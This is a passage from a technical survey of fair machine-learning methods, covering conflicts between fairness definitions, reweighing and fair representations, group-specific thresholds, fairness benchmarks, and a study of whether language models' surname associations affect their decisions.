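| True positive and true negative rates together | Error Parity, LAFTR | 2 |
| Positive predictive value (share of approved people who repay) | two fairret penalties | 2 |
| False omission rate (share of refused people who would have repaid) | two fairret penalties | 2 |
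| F1 score | two fairret penalties | 2 |

Exponentiated Gradient is the packaged implementation of the reductions approach, and LAFTR trains a representation that makes the group hard for a second network to predict. Label Flipping and Prevalence Sampling are left out because they don't target a fairness definition.

Ten methods give 45 pairwise comparisons. If both methods must be able to target the scored definition, 21 comparisons remain for demographic parity, six for equal opportunity and one for predictive parity. The predictive parity comparison is between two penalties from the same package.

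Some of these counts are debatable. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates, so one could add LAFTR to the second row, but Defrance and colleagues say that it can't pursue equal opportunity directly. They also don't list equalized odds for Exponentiated Gradient, although it is one of the two main examples in the paper that introduced the method. The list describes particular software versions, and other implementations of the same methods could have more options.

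Even among methods set to the same definition, one of the two fairret penalties, called Norm, may have a further advantage in this benchmark. Norm is built from the same relative deviations from the overall rate that *ABCFair* uses to score a model, and the same three researchers wrote *fairret* and *ABCFair*. Other methods train on related measures. The second fairret penalty uses the distance to the closest fair model, and Exponentiated Gradient limits plain differences between a group's rate and the overall rate.

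### What one gap implies about another

Suppose a method does its job perfectly on its own target. What it will score on a different definition depends partly on the base rates, meaning the share of each group whose true label is positive. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The people a lender approves either repay or default, so

positive rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

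To compare men with women, imagine a third group with the men's base rate and the women's TPR and FPR. The men differ from this imaginary group only in how the lender treats people with the same label, and the women differ from it only in their base rate. Adding the two differences gives

gap in positive rates = p(men) × gap in TPR + (1 − p(men)) × gap in FPR + gap in base rates × (TPR(women) − FPR(women))

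where every gap is the men's value minus the women's. For the lender's original classifier, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. Half of the 0.20 gap in approvals comes from the difference in repayment rates.

Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. The first two terms are then zero, and the third is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calculating the positive rates directly gives the same gap, since one group's rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 and the other's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A benchmark that scored demographic parity with a permitted violation of 0.05 would reject this model.

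Better training would not shrink the gap, which is 0.3 × (TPR − FPR) and so grows as the model gets better at distinguishing borrowers who repay from those who default. For a perfect model, the gap is 0.30. To get it below 0.05 while still satisfying equalized odds, the model would need a TPR less than 0.17 above its FPR. For example, it could approve 50% of borrowers who repay and 34% of those who default.

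Conversely, a model can reach demographic parity only if the first two terms cancel the third. Method A, for example, approved exactly half of each group. The difference in base rates contributes +0.108 to its approval gap, while its lower TPR for men contributes −0.075 and its lower FPR for men −0.033, so the three terms sum to zero. When base rates differ and the model is informative, demographic parity therefore requires at least one of TPR and FPR to be higher for the group with the lower base rate.

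### Which definitions can hold together

Bargh and colleagues state this arithmetic as a theorem. If equalized odds and demographic parity both hold, then either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model approves people who will repay at the same rate as people who will default, so it does no better than approving applicants at random.

They illustrate the options with a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom a tenth would:

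| Percentages for experienced / young workers | TPR | FPR | Preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Equalized odds | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 | 43 / 34 |
| Parity and equal TPR | 70 / 70 | 10 / 26 | 30 / 30 |
| Parity and equal FPR | 45 / 80 | 30 / 30 | 35 / 35 |

Only the lottery satisfies every definition. Bargh and colleagues worry about the many audits that check only demographic parity, often because the true labels are unknown. The last two rows would pass such an audit despite large gaps in error rates, and the second row would fail it even though the bank treats people with the same label alike.

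Two older results concern other pairs of definitions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The definition of positive predictive value (PPV) can be rearranged to

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

so if two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. There are two exceptions, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes: equal base rates, or a model that makes no false positives at all. Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An earlier version of the paper (2016) gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal TPR would have a false positive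 rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS did roughly satisfy predictive parity at most cut-offs, and its error rates were unequal.

The other result is about soft scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are in fact positive. People with a positive label should have the same average score in every group, and so should people with a negative label. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's total score equal to its number of positives, which means

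(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

for every group. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and y = 0.8, the first group needs x = 0.30 and the second needs x = 0.09, so the averages can't match. Two groups with different base rates can agree only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

After these negative results, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, asked which combinations do work. They took the seven definitions in the fairret table above and checked every combination for two groups. They counted a combination as possible if it leaves the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions some room to vary, over a real range of unequal base rates. All 21 pairs are possible, along with five of the 35 triples and no set of four. (One of the seven is "predictive equality", by which they mean equal false omission rates. Bargh and colleagues use the same name for equal false positive rates.)

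The result for pairs means that a method that targets demographic parity can also satisfy equal opportunity. The lender could approve 70% of the people who would repay in each group and still approve half of each group overall. But it would have to approve 37% of the women who would default and 20% of the men who would, and its accuracy would be 70%, compared with 75% for methods A and B.

One of the five possible triples combines demographic parity with equal TPR and equal FPR. This agrees with Bargh and colleagues despite the apparent contradiction, because the equations in *Maximal Fairness* also force TPR to equal FPR. The triple counts as possible only because a lottery can approve any share of applicants from 0% to 100%. Without that triple, demographic parity combines usefully with at most one other definition on the list. Some of the other triples are more practical. Equalized odds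 and equal accuracy hold together whenever a model makes both kinds of error at the same rate, for instance with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2.

Selecting more fairness definitions in a configurable method does not help if they conflict. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows several definitions at once, but they warn that its guarantees become "vacuous" when the definitions contradict each other.

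### A measured reversal

These theorems establish what is possible when equality is exact. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real model drifts on one definition while it is trained towards another. Rivas and Frank (2026) measured this in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, using the Adult dataset of 45,222 US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. A larger share of the men than of the women have incomes above that level.

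Their method limits the squared difference between men's and women's average scores. They tried five limits from 0.025 down to 0.005, which allow differences of about 0.16 down to 0.07. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without sex as an input, and repeated everything with three random seeds, each with a new split of the data. The study was mainly about adversarial robustness, so all the models compared below were trained on records slightly altered to fool them. The results are for unaltered test data, in percentage points, with standard deviations over the seeds. A positive gap means a higher rate for men.

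| Limit | Logistic: gap in positive rates | Logistic: gap in TPR | Network: gap in positive rates | Network: gap in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | +17.3 ± 4.3 | 18.3 | +8.7 ± 4.9 |
| 0.025 | 14.7 | +9.7 ± 6.3 | 15.0 | +2.1 ± 4.4 |
| 0.020 | 12.1 | +3.6 ± 4.9 | 12.8 | −2.8 ± 4.8 |
| 0.015 | 9.1 | −3.0 ± 4.4 | 10.0 | −8.7 ± 5.4 |
| 0.010 | 6.7 | −7.4 ± 2.5 | 7.9 | −13.5 ± 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | −17.9 ± 5.1 | 4.1 | −21.6 ± 2.9 |

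As the limit tightens, the gap in positive rates keeps shrinking, but the gap in true positive rates shrinks to zero and then grows in women's favour. The logistic model ends up about as far from equal opportunity as it started. A benchmark that ignores the sign would report 17.3 before and 17.9 after, and would not show that the disadvantaged group had changed.

Most of the change came from fewer positive predictions for men. At a limit of 0.015, the logistic model's positive rate fell from 24.9% to 16.5% for men and rose from 6.4% to 7.3% for women. Among people who had high incomes, the share the model correctly classified fell from 58% to 42% for men and rose from 40% to 45% for women.

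Rivas and Frank also prove that demographic parity alone does not determine the direction of the gap in true positive rates. Even with equal base rates, a model can have equal positive rates and any gap in TPR from −1 to +1. Their extreme case is a model that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other, when half of each group is positive. No sensible training would produce such a model, so the theorem is mostly a warning against inferring one measure from the other. Their exact condition for a reversal is that women's TPR must gain on men's by more than the original gap. The identity above is more informative about Adult. Because men have the higher base rate, a useful model can approach parity in approvals only by opening a gap in women's favour in TPR, FPR or both.

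The direction of the trend is clear, but the limit at which the gap changes sign is uncertain, because the spread across seeds is larger than the average gap when that average is near zero. Under the strongest attack, at a limit of 0.015, the logistic model's gap was −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 for the three seeds. Across all combinations of model, seed and attack strength, 18 of 24 sequences changed sign between the loosest and the tightest limit. These sequences are not independent, because the four attack strengths re-test the same trained models, so they amount to six series. Some of the sequences that did not change sign may already have been negative at the loosest limit, which is plausible for the network. The study covers one dataset and one sensitive attribute. It also did not test the parity limit with ordinary training, where the reversal might come at different limits.

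### When a configurable method deserves its win

Whether it is unfair to score Prejudice Remover on equal opportunity depends on what someone concludes from the score. A lender that has to give creditworthy men and women the same chance of a loan needs a method that achieves this, whatever the method was designed to do. For this lender, the lack of a setting for equal opportunity is a real weakness, and a configurable method's higher score is a fair reason to prefer it. Defrance and colleagues have this use in mind when they suggest that practitioners first choose the statistic that fits their situation.

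The win doesn't show that the same method would win under other definitions, such as demographic parity, where Prejudice Remover might do better. It also doesn't show that one kind of penalty is a better idea than the other, since a researcher could write a version of the losing penalty that takes the true label into account.

A method that can't target a definition may also score well on it, as Prejudice Remover and LAFTR did on equal opportunity in *ABCFair*. The Adult results suggest one way this can happen. The logistic model there had a limit only on average scores, yet at two of the five limits its average gap in true positive rates was under four points. The gap was small there only because it was passing through zero as the limit tightened, before growing large in the opposite direction. A benchmark that tested all five limits and kept the best result would still credit the method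 with near-equal opportunity. Someone who then tightened the limit to make the model fairer would make equal opportunity worse.

The same limit on violations can also be stricter under one definition than under another. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed all 553 million possible sets of results for 56 people in two groups. They found that equal opportunity and predictive parity react more strongly than accuracy equality when one label becomes rare. If each group contains only one person who repays, the gap in true positive rates can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a limit of 0.05 requires exact equality. They treat every set of results as equally likely, which isn't true of real models, but small numbers of positive cases cause the same problem in practice.

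Averaging scores over many definitions favours configurable methods. If a benchmark scored the ten methods on the seven statistics that fairret supports, it would produce 70 scores. In 25 of them, the method could have targeted the scored definition. The two fairret penalties would account for 14 of those 25 and Prejudice Remover for only one, so six of the seven scores in Prejudice Remover's average would be for definitions that its users cannot select.

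## Evidence on stages: what changing data, representations or outputs does to the scored definition

A method can target the same definition that a benchmark scores but apply it to something other than the final decisions. Of the methods that Defrance and colleagues list for the positive rate, Data Repairer changes the features in the dataset, and Learning Fair Representations changes the internal code that represents each person. Another model then has to turn the features or the code into approvals, and that step can lose parity.

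### Changing the training data

The record weights from the lender example, P(S)·P(Y) / P(S, Y), are the simplest case. Kamiran and Calders (2011) call this method reweighing in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each weight is the share of records that a combination of group and label would have if the two were independent, divided by its actual share. Group and label are therefore independent in the weighted data.

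Take two groups of 100 people, with 60 positive labels in group A and 30 in group B:

| | Records | Expected under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 60 | 100 × 90 / 200 = 45 | 0.75 |
| A, negative | 40 | 100 × 110 / 200 = 55 | 1.375 |
| B, positive | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| B, negative | 70 | 55 | 0.786 |

After weighting, both groups have a positive label rate of exactly 45%. The AIF360 documentation says that reweighing is meant to "ensure fairness before classification", which refers to the training data and not to the classifier's predictions. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on such data is "likely" to make fairer predictions.

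Reweighing can fail to reduce the gap in approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A has either a good credit file and always repays, or a bad one and never does. Nobody in group B has a file. In group B, 30% repay in the original data and 45% in the weighted data. Both figures are below 50%, so a model that maximises accuracy refuses everyone in group B. It approves everyone in group A with a good file. In the weighted data, that is 45% of group A and none of group B, a gap of 0.45. But real applicants are not weighted, and 60 of the 100 people in group A have good files. On unmodified data, which Kamiran and Calders use for all their tests, the gap is therefore 0.60, the same as without reweighing.

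Reweighing raised group B's score from 0.30 to 0.45 and left group A's average at 0.60, which halved the gap in average scores. Whether this changes any decision depends on the threshold. A lender with a threshold of 0.4 would refuse all of group B before reweighing and approve all of it afterwards, so the gap in approval rates would go from 0.60 in favour of A to 0.40 in favour of B.

Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes labels instead of weights. Here it would turn 15 negative labels in group B into positive ones and 15 positive labels in group A into negative ones. That wouldn't help either, because 45% of the people without a file would still have positive labels. On real data, massaging can be more selective. It ranks people by their predicted chance of a positive label and relabels those closest to the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to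 alter a decision. Preferential sampling, a related method, duplicates or removes records near the boundary. On US census data, these two methods gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than reweighing, which treats all records with the same group and label alike. With preferential sampling, the gap in positive rates of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 17.9% to 0.1%. Equalising label rates in the data can therefore make the rates of positive decisions almost equal, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

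Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, work out what a guarantee would require. They call a data distribution "ideal" if the best classifier for it is exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing someone. For a single feature that follows a bell curve among repayers and among defaulters in each group, such as a credit rating, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if three things are the same in both groups:

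- the distance between the average repayer and the average defaulter, measured in standard deviations of the repayers
- the ratio of the repayers' standard deviation to the defaulters'
- the ratio of repayers to defaulters

Reweighing addresses only the last of the three conditions. The credit-file example fails because the feature separates repayers from defaulters completely in one group and not at all in the other.

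Two groups can have the same error rates even if their scores are distributed differently. Suppose male repayers score 70 on average and male defaulters 50, with a standard deviation of 10, while female repayers score 60 on average and female defaulters 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The averages are two standard deviations apart in both groups. If half of each group repays, the most accurate thresholds are 60 for men and 55 for women, and both groups have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Because the base rates are equal, these thresholds also give demographic parity.

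Sharma and colleagues then search for the ideal distribution nearest to the real one. Their guarantee assumes the best possible classifier, which can use group membership, and features that follow the assumed curves. It applies only to people drawn from the ideal distribution. If a lender alters only its training data, new applicants still come from the old distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. One way around this is to apply the same shift to new cases, as they do with a language model's internal representations when it predicts people's occupations from short biographies.

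They argue that requiring every possible classifier to be fair would force the groups' distributions to be nearly identical, which they call "absurd", so they restrict the guarantee to the best classifier. Work on fair representations has mostly tried to make every possible classifier fair.

### Changing the representation

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, imagine two parties. An impartial one converts each person's features into a code that hides their group, and a vendor then trains any classifier it likes on the codes. The method chooses a set of prototypes, which are typical points in the space of features. It describes each person by their degree of membership in each prototype, which is higher for closer prototypes, and the memberships add up to 1. A person's score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by membership. Training minimises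 a sum of three terms:

- the difference between the groups' average memberships, added up over the prototypes
- the error in reconstructing the original features from the memberships
- the error in predicting the label

Zemel and colleagues state that the first term, the fairness term, is "not a direct encoding" of fair decisions. They prove that if it is zero, both groups have the same average score, but approval rates can still differ. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Half of group A belongs entirely to the first and half entirely to the second, while everyone in group B belongs half to each. Average memberships are equal, so the fairness term is zero, and the average score is 0.6 in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of group A and all of group B.

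The guarantee would be stronger if the vendor never saw the memberships. The impartial party could instead draw one prototype at random for each person, using that person's memberships as the probabilities, and give the vendor only that prototype. The vendor would then see half of each group as the first prototype and half as the second, so no rule it applied to the prototypes could treat the groups differently on average.

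This is a special case of a general bound. Let Z be whatever the vendor receives. The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference in probability that any event involving Z can have:

TV = max over all sets E of | P(Z ∈ E | A) − P(Z ∈ E | B) |

If a decision rule uses only Z and approves the codes in a set E, its gap in positive rates is | P(Z ∈ E | A) − P(Z ∈ E | B) |. TV is the maximum of this expression over all sets, so the gap can't exceed TV. The same bound holds for the gap in average soft scores, because that gap is at most the average of the positive-rate gaps across thresholds, and each of those is at most TV.

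For example, suppose Z can take three values:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The distance is 0.10, which is also the largest gap that any choice of approved codes can give. Approving only code 1 gives this gap, as does approving codes 1 and 2.

The bound also holds for ordinary features. *FairSHAP* (2025), which edits training records, bounds the gap between groups' average scores by the sum of two sources of unfairness. The first is how much a person's score changes if only their recorded group changes, and the second is the total variation distance between the groups' remaining features. In the credit-file example, the model doesn't use the group, but the remaining features don't overlap at all, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows a gap of any size.

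### Why a failed adversary is weak evidence

To make the distance small, a method has to measure it, and with hundreds of dimensions nobody can check every set of codes. LAFTR, which Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, introduced, uses a second network for this. An encoder produces the code, a classifier predicts the label from it, and an adversary tries to guess the group from it. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder so that the classifier does well and the adversary does badly. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

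(share of A it identifies correctly) + (share of B it identifies correctly) − 1

A random guesser scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the table above, the best adversary guesses A for codes 1 and 2 and B for code 3, and scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.10, the same as the total variation distance.

That is no coincidence. Any rule for approving loans can also serve as a rule for guessing the group, by guessing A whenever the rule approves, or B if it approves group B more often. Its score as an adversary is then equal to its gap in positive rates. The best possible adversary does at least as well, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of every downstream classifier. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the true label and compare the groups separately among positives and negatives. (They define equal opportunity on people with Y = 0, so a reader who expects the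 usual definition would get a different error rate.)

The proof assumes the best possible adversary. A trained adversary may fall short of that, so its score is only a lower bound on the distance. If it scores 0.02, the true distance may be anywhere from 0.02 to 1. Madras and colleagues warn that a weak adversary leads the data owner to underestimate the unfairness.

Suppose the code consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The two numbers are always equal for men and always opposite for women, and all four combinations are equally common. Each number averages 0 in both groups, so a logistic regression trained to predict the group does no better than chance. A small decision tree that compares the two numbers is right every time. The distance is 1, and a vendor using such a tree could approve every man and no woman.

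Limited data cause a similar problem, because an auditor has only a sample of the codes. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) bounds how far an audit can underestimate the true distance. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. It is also larger for codes that retain more information about the original features.

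Other researchers replace the adversary's score with quantities that limit the gap for every decision rule. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses the lowest error rate, averaged over the two groups, that any method could achieve when guessing the group from the code. If that rate is 45%, no decision based on the code can have a gap above 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* uses mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about the group. For two groups of equal size, the gap is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information in natural units. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 this way requires I ≤ 0.005, which is strict given that a code that reveals the group completely has I ≈ 0.69. The user also needs a reliable upper limit on I, which a network trained on a finite sample doesn't automatically provide.

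### A recent method and the limits of its guarantee

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dimensions of a network's representation into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space. A dimension goes into the Fair Space if its values vary less among people with the same label than among people in the same group. The final classifier receives only the Fair Space. A further penalty reduces the statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, and increases it for the Sensitive Space, so that the Sensitive Space holds the information about the group instead.

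Their theorem bounds the distance between the groups' average logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. The bound gets tighter as the Fair Space gets smaller and less dependent on the group. The theorem assumes that the final layer is linear and uses a linear measure of dependence, which is zero whenever the groups have the same average code. The averages match in the example with two numbers, but a lender who adds the numbers and approves totals above 1 would approve half of the men and no women. In training, Shkabrii and colleagues use a stronger measure that also detects non-linear dependence, but they report that a non-linear model can still recover the sensitive attribute from the Fair Space.

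Their experiments measure the gap in predicted classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the Adult census data, this gap fell from 19.4 percentage points for an ordinary network to 1.0 with their method. At the least favourable threshold, however, it fell from 36.6 points to 19.8. Predicted scores on this dataset cluster below 0.5, so near-parity at the default threshold is little evidence of parity for a user who needs a lower one.

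On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. The gap between women's and men's positive rates, the shares predicted attractive, fell from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a result by Zhao and Gordon that explains why narrowing the gap further raises the minimum error. A group's positive rate can differ from its base rate, the share labelled attractive, only if the model makes errors, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in positive rates. The base rates here differ by 40 points, so the error rates must total at least 21.7 points.

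The main attraction of a fair representation is that other people can reuse it. To test this, Shkabrii and colleagues learned a Fair Space for predicting high cheekbones, then trained a new classifier on it to predict age without using gender information. Across three pretrained image models, the fairness gap on the new task was 9 to 12 points, compared with 21 to 24 without the method, a reduction of roughly half. A benchmark that scores only the original task would not measure this improvement.

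### Changing the outputs

Group-specific thresholds avoid the problem of the missing last step, because they act on the decisions themselves. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the best-known version in 2016. The lender keeps its model and looks for a threshold in each group that makes the chosen rates equal. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, and 100 men and 100 women have these scores:

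| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 60 men and 40 women and makes 144 correct decisions out of 200. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.3 adds the 20 women who score 0.4, which closes the gap in positive rates. Eight of those women repay and twelve default, so the lender makes four more mistakes and accuracy falls from 72% to 70%. The drop is small because the model was least certain about these women.

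The lender can switch to equal opportunity just by moving the thresholds. At the common threshold, the lender approves 44 of the 56 men who repay (79%) and 28 of the 44 women who repay (64%). Approving all the women who score 0.4 would raise the women's rate to 82%, so to equalize the rates exactly, the lender has to approve about four fifths of those women, chosen by lot. Equalized odds requires more random selection, because one threshold per group has to match two rates at once.

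*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Lipton and colleagues that, for a given limit on the gap in positive rates, the most accurate classifier uses group-specific thresholds. Whether real thresholds match every other method has to be tested by experiment. The parity is exact only for the people on whom the lender chose the thresholds, and will be approximate for new applicants.

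The improvement still won't show up in a benchmark that measures mean-score parity. Thresholds don't change the soft scores, so in the example the averages remain 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women, and the violation is 0.12 both before and after thresholding.

The bigger obstacle is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for someone's ethnicity before predicting their credit score. In US employment law, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans different cut-off scores by race or sex, even to remedy past disadvantage. Before *FRAPPÉ*, Kamiran and Calders had analysed group-specific cut-offs and set them aside for this kind of reason, treating them as a theoretical best case for methods that don't use the group at decision time.

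### Where the stage labels blur

In-processing methods seem to avoid that objection, since the finished model takes no sensitive attribute as input. To examine what such models do instead, Lohaus and colleagues trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They used 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, such as "smiling" and "young", with twelve penalty strengths for each pair. After training, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer.

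In 71 of the 72 pairs, the protected attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predict attractiveness, the accuracy of guessing gender from their representations rose by about eight points, to 98%, even as their decisions became fairer.

This makes sense if the networks were learning group-specific thresholds. To check, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does so openly. It has one output f for the target and another output g that estimates gender as a number close to 0 or 1. The final decision depends on whether

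f + a₁g + a₂ > 0

The threshold on f is −a₂ for people with g = 0 and −a₂ − a₁ for people with g = 1. Both outputs are linear functions of the same last layer, so they can be merged into a single output, giving a network with an ordinary architecture. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the merged network reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining the penalised network from a new random start did.

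The researchers then replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. For networks trained on massaged labels, it changed up to 35%. This suggests that in these cases pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing all produced roughly the same decision rule, with a threshold that depends on apparent gender. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this probably counts as disparate treatment under US law, which means treating people differently because of their group.

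They limit the claim to some methods on some datasets. The effect was small where the penalty had barely reduced the gap, as in one experiment on smiling. A face reveals gender far more reliably than a loan application does, so a network for credit decisions may have less information about gender to use. They don't expect the result to hold for fair representations, which try to remove information about the group from the last layer.

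A penalised network and LAFTR can both reach a small gap in positive rates, even though the penalised network encodes the group and LAFTR hides it. If a linear classifier can identify 98% of each gender from a layer of the penalised network, the total variation distance between the genders' representations is at least 0.96, and a different classifier trained on that layer could have a gap of 0.96. The small distance that fair representations aim for is therefore sufficient for parity but not necessary. A benchmark that scores only final decisions can't distinguish the two networks, although only the one that hides the group would be safe to hand to a vendor.

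FRAPPÉ crosses the boundary in the other direction by turning an in-processing penalty into a post-processing step. It leaves the trained model f alone and adds a correction T that depends on the person's features:

fair score = f(x) + T(x)

The correction is often just a linear model. Training keeps the fair scores close to the original ones while reducing the same fairness penalty that an in-processing method would use.

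For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that the two procedures give the same model. The prediction loss of such a model with parameters θ has the form F(θ) − θ·G, where G depends only on the data. The base model θ₀ minimises this loss, so the slope of F at θ₀ equals G. FRAPPÉ measures the distance of a new model from the base model as

D = F(θ) − F(θ₀) − G·(θ − θ₀)

Rearranging this gives the new model's loss minus the base model's loss. Since the base model's loss is fixed, minimising the distance plus a fairness penalty is the same as minimising the new model's prediction loss plus that penalty.

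The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in experiments with three fairness definitions, the FRAPPÉ versions had Pareto frontiers similar to those of the original methods. They also needed much less computation. Producing one method's frontier on the Adult data took 85 minutes with in-processing and 12 with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train the base model. When only a small part of the data recorded the sensitive attribute, FRAPPÉ did clearly better, because the in-processing version overfitted the few people whose group was recorded.

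Unlike group-specific thresholds, the correction doesn't need the sensitive attribute at decision time, but it uses features that can act as proxies for it. On the Adult dataset, the correction was correlated with gender, as Ţifrea and colleagues expected, and also with marital status and family relationship among people of the same gender. The correction uses a borrowed fairness penalty, so it targets the same definition of fairness as that penalty.

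Users can therefore learn from the stage label what access a method needs, but not which quantity it equalises or how. If a benchmark found that in-processing beats post-processing, the result might depend on whether someone had entered the same penalty as an in-processing or a post-processing method.

### Bias inside language models and in their decisions

Research on language has tested whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its applications. The usual internal measure for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It checks, for instance, whether men's names lie closer to career words than women's names do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared WEAT with violations of equal opportunity and predictive parity in several tasks and languages.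 Positive correlations appeared only in very restricted settings, and many cases showed no correlation or a negative one.

Part of the mismatch came from measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with the same words in both measures and found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a performance gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task. The correlation also depends on the dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset, but not when the internal bias was measured on a different one (r² = 0.025).

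Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, ran a similar test on eight current language models, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. When forced to guess, seven of the eight associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association and almost no effect on decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had the weakest of the seven significant associations and the only effect on decisions that was significant at the usual level.

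Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. But Gemini's results show that a model's large internal association can barely affect its decisions, at least when the model also has relevant evidence about each candidate, as it did here.

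## Benchmarks that run many methods through one pipeline

Most of the experiments so far test one method or idea. Benchmarks compare many methods at once, so they can measure how much the ranking changes with the fairness definition used for scoring, the groups or the type of output.

Sorelle Friedler and colleagues published one of the first broad comparisons in 2019. They found that many fairness measures correlate strongly with one another, which suggests that scoring a method on a different definition from the one it targets often does little harm. Results also shifted when they changed only the random split into training and test data, so a ranking from a single split may be luck. Defrance and colleagues count four methods in that study, while a 2023 study by Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues compared 17. The most successful of the 17 gave the best trade-off between fairness and performance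 in only 30% of scenarios.

### A benchmark limited to one stage

Inconsistent data preparation also makes published results hard to compare. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) collected the accuracies that five earlier papers had reported on two standard datasets. The accuracies differed by up to 17 percentage points on the Adult census data and 9 points on the German credit data. Han and colleagues attribute this to how researchers prepared and split the data. Random splits alone can't explain the 17-point spread on Adult, because the accuracy of their own unmodified network there had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over ten splits. But the five papers also tested different fairness methods, which reduce accuracy by different amounts, so part of the spread may come from the methods.

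FFB, short for Fair Fairness Benchmark, prepares every dataset the same way. It covers only in-processing methods, yes-or-no predictions and two groups at a time. Its results come from 45,079 training runs with seven methods:

- three penalties on gaps between groups, one each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds
- Prejudice Remover and HSIC, which penalise statistical dependence between the prediction and the group
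- LAFTR and adversarial debiasing, whose adversary sees the prediction instead of the representation

The main comparison scores methods by the gap in positive rates and by the area between the groups' cumulative score curves (the Wasserstein distance described earlier). It leaves out the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds, so it avoids the worst mismatches between what a method targets and how it is scored. Han and colleagues divide each result by the unmodified network's result so that they can combine datasets in one plot.

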